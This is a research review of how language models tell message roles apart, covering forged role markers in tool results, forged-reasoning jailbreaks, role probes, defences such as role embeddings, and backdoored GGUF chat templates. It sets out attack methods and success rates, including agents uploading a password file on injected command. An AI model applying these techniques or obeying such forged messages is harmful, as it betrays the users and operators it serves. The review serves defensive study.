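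Further tests confirm that Qwen3 8B recognises its own markers from their spelling. Zhan and colleagues compared attacks using plain words, an invented marker of the same shape, and the real marker written in ordinary tokens. As the text came closer to the real marker, the attack success rate rose on Qwen3 8B (20.4%, 39.6%, 74.7%) but fell on Llama 3.1 (52.0%, 46.1%, 40.2%). Capitalising the first letter of each ordinary-text marker lowered the success rate by 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3 8B but made little difference on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS.

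The form of the forged conversation also affects how often models obey it. One version included a false assistant message reporting that the tool had worked, followed by a forged user request. Qwen3 8B followed this version in about 94% of cases, whether the role markers were encoded as real special tokens or as ordinary ones. Llama 3.1 followed it every time with special tokens and in 45.4% of cases with ordinary ones.

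Deng and colleagues concluded from experiments on Qwen3 8B that a model responds to tag-like syntax rather than to particular tokens. Splitting each marker into single characters barely changed the probability of the attacker's tool call, but replacing the angle brackets with their HTML codes reduced it to 46.29%, and removing them reduced it to 0.05%.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the single-character split on that model and counted successful attacks. The split lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. To reproduce the earlier measure, they supplied the beginning of a tool call and measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool next. That measure misses every case in which the model would not have started a call. Deng and colleagues' result about the brackets still suggests that syntax matters on Qwen3 8B, but their test can't show that special tokens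 don't matter.

Reasoning explains part of Qwen3's behaviour. With reasoning turned off, the success rate of ordinary-text markers on the 8B model fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while real special tokens worked slightly better than before. In many of the failures, the model made no tool call. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a real special token makes the model act without reasoning first, whereas with ordinary text it often has to infer from the characters that a new message has begun.

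The researchers also examined what gives a special token its effect by replacing only the vectors of the forged special tokens. A vector is the list of numbers, learned in training, that a model substitutes for a token's ID before processing it. On Llama 3.1, the vector of an unrelated special token kept the attack at 96.1%, and the vector of the most similar ordinary token kept it at 98.4%. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker gave only 58.4%. The model therefore responds to a certain kind of vector, and a few ordinary tokens have vectors close enough to work.

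This response appears to come from chat training. Zhan and colleagues gave the same poisoned prompts to three base models and their chat versions. All three chat versions favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were special tokens. None of the base models did, and two favoured it less.

The difference between encodings was smaller on AgentDojo, where attacks succeed less often. Across 409 pairs of user task and attack, writing the role markers in ordinary rather than special tokens reduced the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3 8B and 6.8 on Qwen3 32B. In the travel tasks of a second test, the 32B model followed the attack in 21.2% of cases with special tokens and 1.6% with ordinary ones.

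Zhan and colleagues point out that their 71.5% for GLM-4.5 matches the rate in the earlier paper, but the match doesn't establish that the hosted model in the ChatInject tests received real special tokens. The earlier rate is for the seven-turn dialogue. The single instruction, which is closer to their own attack, succeeded in 57.3% of cases.

### How role probes work

A model may obey injected text because it misidentifies the text's source, or it may identify the source correctly and obey anyway. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations, so Ye and colleagues built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a token.

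Role markers and style almost always match in real conversations. Text between user markers sounds like a user, and text in the reasoning section sounds like reasoning. A probe trained on such conversations could identify the style and ignore the markers. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage in each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This produced 1,250 examples, or about 1.28 million tokens. The wording of a passage is the same in every role, so it can't help the probe tell the roles apart.

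A probe could still identify the role from position, because many models place the final answer after a reasoning section, which puts assistant text later in the sequence. To prevent this, the researchers filled that section with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the examples for the other roles. They also excluded the markers themselves, so the probe measures only how a marker changes the model's processing of the text inside it.

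The probe uses logistic regression. For each token, the model computes a vector *h* of activations at a given layer, and the probe turns it into a probability for each role *r*:

```
P(r | h) = exp(w[r] · h + b[r]) / sum over all roles s of exp(w[s] · h + b[s])
```

Training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b* so that the correct role gets a high probability. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness" (from "chain of thought") and the probability for the user role "Userness". They accepted a probe only if it worked on unseen web text and identified roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

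### Style and labels in conflict

The researchers applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model. They ran it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with one pair of user markers around the whole text. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to the role each part originally had:

| Part of the conversation | Correct markers | No markers | User markers around everything |
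|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probe learned only from the effects of markers, yet its estimate for the reasoning hardly changed when the markers were missing or wrong. Even when user markers surrounded all the text, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "sounds like reasoning" and "has the reasoning label" in much the same way, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

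One conversation could be a special case, so they repeated the test with user messages from 200 conversations on four open models. When they placed text in a user's style between tool markers, its Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct markers. The probability of the tool role never reached 20%. Attacks on agents usually work the same way, by placing a request that sounds like the user's in a tool result.

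Position also affects the estimate. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe identified text near the start of the input as system text even without a label. It gave a correctly marked system message at position 100 only about a 5% probability of being system text. This may help explain why models sometimes follow the user when a user message contradicts the system message. In 160 such conflicts, the probe's estimates were a better predictor than text length of which instruction the model followed.

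The cues can be as small as a missing space. In GPT-OSS-20B's format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token ID from "The" in the middle of a sentence. Only the version without the space raised CoTness sharply.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to imitate that style and have the model treat the text as its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. Another language model writes a short passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a policy allows the harmful request. The attacker then sends the request and the passage in a single user message. The attack needs no role markers, so encoding message text separately can't stop it.

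Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on StrongReject's 313 harmful requests. Without the forgery, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the two GPT-OSS models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on models from other developers, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6. All of these models now have successors, and Ye and colleagues expect developers to train new ones to recognise this particular pattern.

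In one variation of the attack, the forged reasoning gave an absurd justification, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. This worked about as well as a plausible justification (60% against 63%), so the attack didn't depend on a convincing argument.

In the other variation, a language model rewrote the forged reasoning in normal prose and kept its content. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers then removed single features of the style on GPT-OSS-20B:

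| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All features of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate above 80% for the unmodified attack on this model, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact rates. Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single common phrase still made a large difference.

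Forged reasoning also worked in tool results. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden request to upload a file of passwords and keys. When the page contained the request without forged reasoning, most of the models followed it in at most 2% of 100 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B followed it in 26%. When forged reasoning was added, every model followed it in 56% to 70% of attempts. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands and the agent had noted that such uploads weren't allowed, but it still sent the file.

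Ye and colleagues see this as evidence that the models resist ordinary injections because they recognise familiar attacks, not because they recognise the tool role. They argue that a model that identified the text as coming from a web page would reject it however it was written.

### From perceived role to obedience

Attacks on agents usually contain a command but no forged reasoning. To study these attacks, Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Some used plain words to label the following text as coming from the user or another role. Others used chat formats from 14 other models or slightly altered markers, and 30 contained no information about the role.

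The wrappers changed how the probe classified the command. Only 24% of the wrappers presented the command as coming from the user, but every wrapper in the top 5% by Userness did. The foreign formats are the most relevant to ordinary-text markers, because GPT-OSS-20B normally has no special tokens for the markers they use. However, one of the five highest-ranked wrappers used the model's own markers with the role name in capitals, and those markers may have reached the model as real special tokens.

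The researchers ran 1,000 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, each with a randomly chosen wrapper and one of ten Wikipedia pages. They measured the Userness of the command before the model generated anything, then grouped the attempts by Userness. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

This could simply mean that wrappers naming the user are better attacks for some other reason. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that includes the role the wrapper named:

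```
log(p / (1 - p)) = -2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 user - 0.64 tool
```

Here *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and *U* is the command's Userness, from 0 to 1. The terms *user* and *tool* are each 1 if the wrapper named that role and 0 otherwise. When the wrapper named the assistant, the formula predicts that about 17% of attempts succeed at a Userness of 0.1 and about 70% at 0.5. Userness therefore predicts success even among wrappers that name the same role.

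### How much the probes show about cause

The probes show that markers and style have similar effects on part of the model's internal state, and that this state predicts which attacks will work. They don't establish that the state makes the model obey. A change of wording might raise Userness and separately make the command more effective. The regression rules this out only for changes to the role named in the wrapper.

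The experiments on forged reasoning provide stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the style and kept the argument the same. But this also changed the words the model read, which can affect its behaviour in many ways. Ye and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would leave the text alone, shift the activations along the direction the probe found, and check whether the model becomes more obedient. Their comparisons do show that style affects obedience, whether or not it acts through the state the probe measures.

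The probes may also miss information. A linear probe tests for one pattern per role, and the model could encode the label more reliably elsewhere. The probes therefore can't prove Ye and colleagues' strongest claim, that a role boundary "does not exist" in the model's internal representation.

Other evidence shows that labels do affect behaviour. Zhan and colleagues replaced special tokens with ordinary ones that spelled out the same characters. The style was therefore unchanged, but the attack still lost most of its success on three of the four model families. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only the role around an identical text affected whether models explicitly flagged errors.

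These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Ye and colleagues put text written in a familiar style under the wrong label and measured how the model represented it. Zhan and colleagues inserted a false message boundary and counted tool calls. A real special token can make a model treat the text after it as a new message, and the style of that text can still affect which role the model attributes it to.

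The results may differ for models of other sizes or with different training. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and ran all 1,000 agent attempts on the smallest. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so they couldn't probe the closed models on which forged reasoning had worked.

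## Can models be made to keep roles apart?

No published method makes a model keep roles apart reliably, although the correct rule is simple. To identify who sent a piece of text, a model only has to find the last real special token that opened a message before it and read the role that follows the token. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), Ezra Edelman and three colleagues investigated why models don't follow this rule and proposed a way to detect the models' mistakes.

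The rule works only if the inference engine encodes message text separately from the template, so that an attacker can't produce a real special token. Any role confusion that remains after that is a problem in the model.

### Why training need not produce the rule

Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can follow the rule with only two layers. In each layer, a transformer scores the earlier tokens and takes most of its information from those with the highest scores. To decide whether the assistant is answering a user or a tool, the second layer of their network scores the token at position *j* like this:

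```
score(j) = κ·j + β·( role(j) + real(j) + η·forged(j) )
```

The term *role(j)* is 1 if token *j* is the word "user" or "tool". The term *real(j)* is close to 1 if the token comes right after a real opening marker, and *forged(j)* is close to 1 if it comes right after a forged one. All three are otherwise about 0. The constant β is so large that a role word after a marker outscores everything else, and κ makes the latest such word score highest. When the setting η is 0, the network follows the correct rule and ignores forged markers, and when η is 1, it gives them as much weight as real ones.

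In a conversation without forged markers, *forged(j)* is always 0, so η doesn't affect the network's computation. Training on such conversations can't favour the correct rule over one that treats forged markers as real, because both make the same predictions.

The same network can also ignore markers and judge from the wording, since users and tools usually write differently. The three rules give these results:

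| Rule for finding the role | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from the wording | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Trust real and forged markers | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The results for wording hold with high probability if the two styles differ enough. The proof shows that a network can represent all three rules, but not which one it will learn in training.

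### Attacks on recent models

To test closed models, Edelman and colleagues combined both kinds of deception in one attack. They placed the attacker's text in a tool result, where it imitated the end of that result, the model's reply and a new message from the user. The fake user message asked for the attacker's task in the style of a normal user.

They ran the attack on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, using over a hundred random pairs of user task and attacker's task for each model. A model may refuse a harmful task whoever requests it, so they also had the real user request the attacker's task. They then divided the attack's success rate by the rate at which the model obeyed the real user. A ratio of 100% means that the forged message had as much authority as a real one. The last column gives the attack success rate in a second test, which they built themselves:

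| Model | Obeyed real user | Obeyed forged user | Ratio | Success in second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |

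Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks, but it carried out no more of them when the real user asked. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on the task and not on who requested it. Without the comparison, the model would look fairly safe. Its ratio above 100% is within the margin of error.

The second test uses 24 simple tasks in five settings, such as email, calendars and bank accounts. In each task, the model reads one tool result and then makes one call that changes something. The user's task and the attacker's come from the same pool, so most injected requests are as ordinary as the real ones. A few would be harmful as injections, such as paying an invoice to an outside account. Every task ends in a different call, so the call shows whose request the model followed. Without an attack, every model made the right call more than 95% of the time.

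With the attack, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the forged user in more than 95% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in 72.5%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers tested only here, obeyed in 98.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not similarly resistant on AgentDojo, where its ratio was among the highest. The two Claude models with the lowest ratios on AgentDojo almost always obeyed the forged user in the second test.

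The tests assume an attacker who can put any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a structured text format that escapes some characters. With this restriction, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still had a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4. When the tool results were in JSON, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore helped somewhat, but its effect depended on the format and the model.

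The researchers state that the tokenizers split special tokens in tool results, which would mean the models obeyed ordinary text. Only the companies can confirm this for closed models. If this is correct, these models are more vulnerable than three of the four open model families that Zhan and colleagues tested, where ordinary-text markers added little or nothing to the attack. The attacks also differed, as this one forged a longer exchange and matched each speaker's style, while most of Zhan and colleagues' tests forged a single message.

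### Separating style from markers

Ye and colleagues argued that models identify roles mainly by style. To test style and markers separately, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No" with the true answer. The models didn't have to use tools or decide whether to obey an instruction.

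In the test of misleading style, they merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message, with no markers between them, and asked about words from the middle, which came from a different role. In the test of forged markers, they filled all the messages with random web text, so the style gave no information about the sender. They then put forged markers around part of a message and asked about the text inside. For each model, they tried several marker styles and reported the most effective one.

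Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes with forged markers but almost never with misleading style. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with forged markers. The open model Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer every time in both tests.

These results suggest that style isn't the only cue models use to identify a sender. Random web text gives a model no style to go by, yet forged markers still changed its answer about who sent the text. Style outweighs markers in some models, including the four that Ye and colleagues probed, but Gemini 3.6 Flash seems to rely mostly on text that looks like markers. The wording of the question also affected the results, so they don't give a stable ranking of models. A model may also use different cues when acting than when answering a question about the conversation.

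### Knowing a role and giving it authority

A model that identifies every role correctly could still obey the wrong one. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Position, Role or Label?*, using ordinary conflicts instead of attacks. They gave 14 open models contradictory instructions from up to five sources: the operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one task, each source had a different rule for capitalising the same field names, so a program could tell from the reply which source the model had followed.

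Across 1,080 such scenarios, they kept the wording of the instructions fixed and changed only how the instructions reached the model. The three model families behaved differently:

| Model family | Later of two non-operator instructions won | Operator's instruction won when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen3 mostly followed whichever instruction came last, even when the earlier one was in the system message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system, developer and user roles in that order, and its results are consistent with that training. But gpt-oss also differs from the Qwen models in its chat format and the software that ran it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. When those replies are included, the smaller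 gpt-oss model obeyed the operator in only about 35% of cases.

A plain-text label could influence models more than the role itself. Laddha and colleagues tested tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file. They put the operator's policy in either the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or a user message, and used the same words in both to introduce it as the operator's policy. All the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible reason is that chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. No model showed this drop in tasks about output format, which had no such tools.

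Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured the effect of the system role in eight models. They used 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. For each model, they took the rate at which it followed the system message over the user, then subtracted the rate at which it chose the same instruction when both were in the user's message. A positive score means that the system role helped:

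| Model | Effect of the system role, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | -3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | -15 |
| Two Llama models | -26 and -29 |

Gemma 3's score is probably due to its template, which has no separate system role and adds the system message to the user's, so the model can hardly tell them apart. The negative scores are harder to interpret because the comparison moves an instruction to a separate message as well as changing its role. Laddha and colleagues found that when two instructions share a message, the first usually wins, and that putting them in separate user messages lowers how often it wins by 20 to 61 points. The Llama models may therefore be responding partly to the message boundary rather than the system role.

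Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A simple classifier using the activations from just before the model replied was 97% accurate at predicting which side would win, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the messages and which side made which demand. The activations thus contained a clear signal of the outcome, which is not very surprising because the model was about to act on it.

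They then shifted the activations during generation to test cause directly, which Ye and colleagues had not done with their role probes. Shifting them along the average of four classifiers' directions raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to about 16%. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without identifying what controls it. The experiment covered one model and four conflicts about format and wording, and steering had no effect on two of the eight versions of those conflicts.

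### Training against one kind of cue

Developers can add attacks to the training data and teach the model to ignore them. Edelman and colleagues used a toy model to study how this changes the cues a model relies on. It had two layers and read artificial conversations in which users and tools drew their words from different distributions. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
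| Pretraining | 90% text without separators, 10% conversations with markers made of ordinary tokens |
| Chat training | Ordinary conversations with real special tokens |
| Adversarial training | The same, but in half of the documents some messages use another role's words |

After chat training, the toy model inferred roles from wording. It handled ordinary conversations and forged markers well but failed when a tool message was worded like a user's. Adversarial training fixed this failure but made the model follow forged markers it had previously ignored. An attack that combined forged markers with user-like wording worked almost as well after adversarial training as before.

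The toy model's attention followed the same course. It first attended to nearby content words, and later to the latest role word that appeared to start a message, whether the marker before that word was real or forged. The last two stages contained no forged markers, so nothing in training pushed η in the earlier formula toward 0.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the question of who sent which text. One version learned from attacks that used misleading style, and the other from attacks that used forged markers. They tested both on attacks that were not in the training data:

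| Test | Original model | Trained on style | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. Each version learned to resist new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but gained little or no protection against the other kind. The experiment doesn't establish that adversarial training fails in general, since the researchers didn't train a version on both kinds. They also measured only whether the model named the right sender, not whether it obeyed the attacker. They expect that future models may resist these particular attacks, but doubt that adding more examples will ensure that a model learns a robust rule.

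Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found a similar weakness in training for the instruction hierarchy. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with the method of Wallace and colleagues and gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests. They then added an instruction to ignore those limits, either to the user's message or to the system message. A model that recognises roles should treat the two cases differently. The original model refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so it had apparently learned to reject the instruction wherever it appeared.

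To prevent such memorisation, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples that contained no attacks. The system message set a task, such as deciding whether a question was about a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical case. The user's message, such as "What if humans could live forever?", could be read as material for the task or as a separate request, and the correct answer treated it as material.

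The model learned to recognise the kinds of task that usually appeared in system messages. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, its replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of system-message extraction attacks from 33% to 96%. But the model then learned to treat the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. In a test it had passed every time, adding a short general introduction before the real task cut its success rate to below 50%. The researchers got a similar decline by changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, which confirmed that distance from the beginning was the cause.

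### Giving every token a role

A role marker is only a few tokens long, but the message after it may contain thousands. Several research groups have therefore changed the model's input so that every token carries information about its role. The inference engine supplies this information from the original list of messages, so nothing an attacker writes can alter it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned role vector to each token's usual vector. They use four roles, for the system, the user, outside data and the model's output. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in data. Wang and colleagues leave a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's. The three changes are:

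```
role embedding:   input = token vector + role vector
rotation:         input = R × token vector          (data tokens only)
position gap:     first user position = k + 1 + d
```

Here *R* is the rotation, *k* is the position of the last system token and *d* is the size of the gap, usually 256 or 512. Positions within each message stay consecutive.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single sequence with parallel streams, one for each role. At each step the model reads or writes one token in every stream, so it can start answering while the user is still typing. Each token can draw on all earlier positions in all the streams, so information still passes between them. Each stream also has its own learned vector, which is a form of role embedding.

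All four methods require further training. The table gives one result for each, as attack success rates:

| Method | Model | Attack | Ordinary input | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role embeddings | Llama 2 13B | Instruction hidden in data, average of four types | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Rotation | Average of several models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Instruction hidden in data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
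| Position gap | Llama 3 8B | Extracting the system message | 67% | 38% |
| Parallel streams | Qwen3 4B | Instruction hidden in data | 80.7% | 41.9% |

The studies used different training and different baselines, so the rows don't show which method is best. None of these models had trained on attacks, so the improvement came from the new input format, but its size varied by test. With the position gap, Llama 3's resistance to another set of extraction attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Parallel streams barely helped in Gandalf, a game in which the attacker tries to obtain a password. Attacks there still succeeded about 96% of the time.

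A later comparison also casts doubt on role embeddings. Zverev and colleagues trained models with them and found average attack success rates within 0.1 points of an ordinary model's on two benchmarks, and only 1 or 2 points better on two others. Giving a model correct information about roles isn't enough if training doesn't lead it to use that information.

According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams didn't test attacks with forged special tokens. A forged marker in a tool result would still carry the tool's vector or sit in the tool's stream, so these methods may help. In the closest test, by Wu and colleagues, the data contained a false reply to the user's request and then a new instruction. Role embeddings raised resistance from 7% to 40%. Adversarial training with ordinary reserved delimiters and no role embeddings reached 100%,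 but the training had included similar examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it. All these security tests used models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

### Using role probes to detect attacks

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and check for role mistakes. The inference engine has the original message list, which records the true role of every message. If a role probe shows that the model is treating part of a tool result as a user's message, the engine can raise an alarm before the model acts.

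Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each part of the conversation. In a test with 1,000 conversations per condition, this identified every injection and caused no false alarms. But it requires extra computation, and an attacker can instruct the model to say that everything came from a tool. This reduced detection to 0% for Gemma 4 31B and 25% for Qwen3.5-27B. A role probe still caught all of these attacks because it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

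Their probe was trained on whole conversations with real role markers and messages filled with random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues put single passages of web text in different roles. Because the tokens were random, the probe couldn't learn the style of any role. It uses activations from all the model's layers to estimate whether the model treats each token as part of a tool result. The most suspicious token determines the score for the whole message, which prevents an attacker from hiding an injection among harmless text.

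On both models, the probe detected over 99% of the attacks with no false alarms on harmless tool results. It did better than probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 versions based on Ye and colleagues' method. The harmless set contained about 2,150 runs and conversations, too few to measure false alarm rates far below one in a thousand. An agent that reads many thousands of tool results would need a rate that low. The attacks included some written to mislead the model's own answer, but the paper reports none optimised against the probe.

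Role probes did much worse in another study from the same month. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors that use a model's internal state. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their role probe reached 0.707 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.770 on Gemma 4 26B. The set-ups explain much of the difference:

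| | Edelman and colleagues | Gupta and Tembey |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Conversations of random tokens | Single web documents in each role |
| Activations used | All layers | One layer |
| Location of the attack | Tool result | User message, under the heading "External content" |
| What raises the score | A token that the model doesn't treat as tool text | Text that resembles a system message |
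| Score for a message | Highest token | Average of up to 16 tokens |
| Attacks | Role injections that succeeded at least once in eight attempts | Prompt injections of many kinds, most of them unsuccessful |

The location of the outside text matters most. In Gupta and Tembey's test, it was in the user role, so a probe that recognised it as user text would have been correct. They therefore looked for text that the model treated as a system message, but many prompt injections don't imitate system messages. Averaging over 16 tokens can also hide a short injection in a long document.

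When only successful attacks were counted, the role probe's AUROC rose to 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma. On unsuccessful attacks it was 0.631 and 0.757. A detector trained to recognise injections showed the reverse pattern on Qwen, with 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. Obvious injections may be easy both for that detector to find and for the model to reject. A detector that measures how much the model's attention moves from the trusted task to the outside text did best on successful attacks, with 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

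Edelman and colleagues' near-perfect result therefore applies to attacks that imitate another role, on models whose activations the operator can read. Their probe can't detect an injection that persuades the model without imitating another role, so an operator would need another detector for those.

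## What can a maliciously altered template do?

A maliciously altered template can add hidden instructions to the model's prompt. Whoever writes the template controls the real role markers, which an attacker who plants text on a web page has to imitate. If the inference engine runs templates without protection, an altered template can also run commands on the computer that hosts the model.

### How an altered template reaches a user

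Companies usually release a model's weights at full precision. Volunteers then quantize them, storing each weight in fewer bits so the model runs on a smaller computer, and upload the result as a GGUF file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

The engine normally runs whatever template is in the file. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that any program that chats with these models therefore has to include an interpreter for a programming language. Gemma 4's template is a script of about 250 lines.

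An attacker can download a popular model, use standard tools to replace its template, and upload the file again. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the victim's computer, and the weights stay the same. Users often judge a repackaged model by its number of downloads, but a model can be downloaded many times without anyone reading the template.

### Running commands on the host

A malicious template can run commands on the operating system if the Python version of Jinja renders it without restrictions. Templates can read the attributes of Python objects, and some internal attributes lead to functions that run these commands. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) describes this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. The package took the template from the GGUF file and rendered it without a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks dangerous operations.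 OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72.

Jinja has a sandbox that prevents templates from reading private and internal attributes. A stricter version also stops them from changing lists and dictionaries. Jinja's documentation also recommends limiting processor time and memory.

The same mistake reappeared two years later in the inference engine SGLang. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that SGLang's function for ranking documents by relevance rendered templates without a sandbox. CERT/CC had received no reply from the maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* dates the fix to 29 April and lists version 0.5.11 as the first safe release.

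A sandbox can't stop a template from writing misleading text into the prompt, because writing text is a template's normal job.

### How a template backdoor works

A template backdoor is hidden logic in a chat template that adds an attacker's instructions when a conversation meets a chosen condition. Fogel and colleagues define the altered template *T'* in terms of the original *T*:

```
T'(m) = p + T(m)    if the latest user message contains the trigger
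T'(m) = T(m)        otherwise
```

Here *m* is the conversation and *p* is the payload, the attacker's instruction. The altered template puts the payload in the system role, ahead of the operator's system message. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that may be hundreds of lines long.

Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce the same prompt, so a test rendering can look clean. The attacker picks a trigger phrase that the intended victims already use, such as a common way of asking for a careful answer, and doesn't have to be present when someone types it. While an agent calls its tools, the user's request usually remains the latest user message, which keeps the payload in the prompt for the whole task.

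Training on the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect a model here, because the payload arrives in a role the model should obey. Encoding message text separately doesn't help either, because the template's markers are genuine. A role probe would show no error, since the model would correctly treat the payload as a system message.

### Tests on eighteen models

The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, which separate the effect of the trigger phrase from that of the altered template. The payload told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was:

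| Template | Without the trigger phrase | With the trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Altered | Almost unchanged | 14.8% |

In the two "almost unchanged" conditions, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, one model normally said a priest, but it said a doctor when the backdoor was active.

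Models differed in how closely they obeyed the altered template. With the trigger present, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack fell steadily as size increased, from 19.2% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues argue that a model that follows instructions more faithfully is easier to exploit in this way, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

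In another test, the payload told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was present, the models included the address in about 90% of replies if told to make it visible, 81% if told to hide it in a comment, and 67% if told to encode it. They never included it in the other three conditions.

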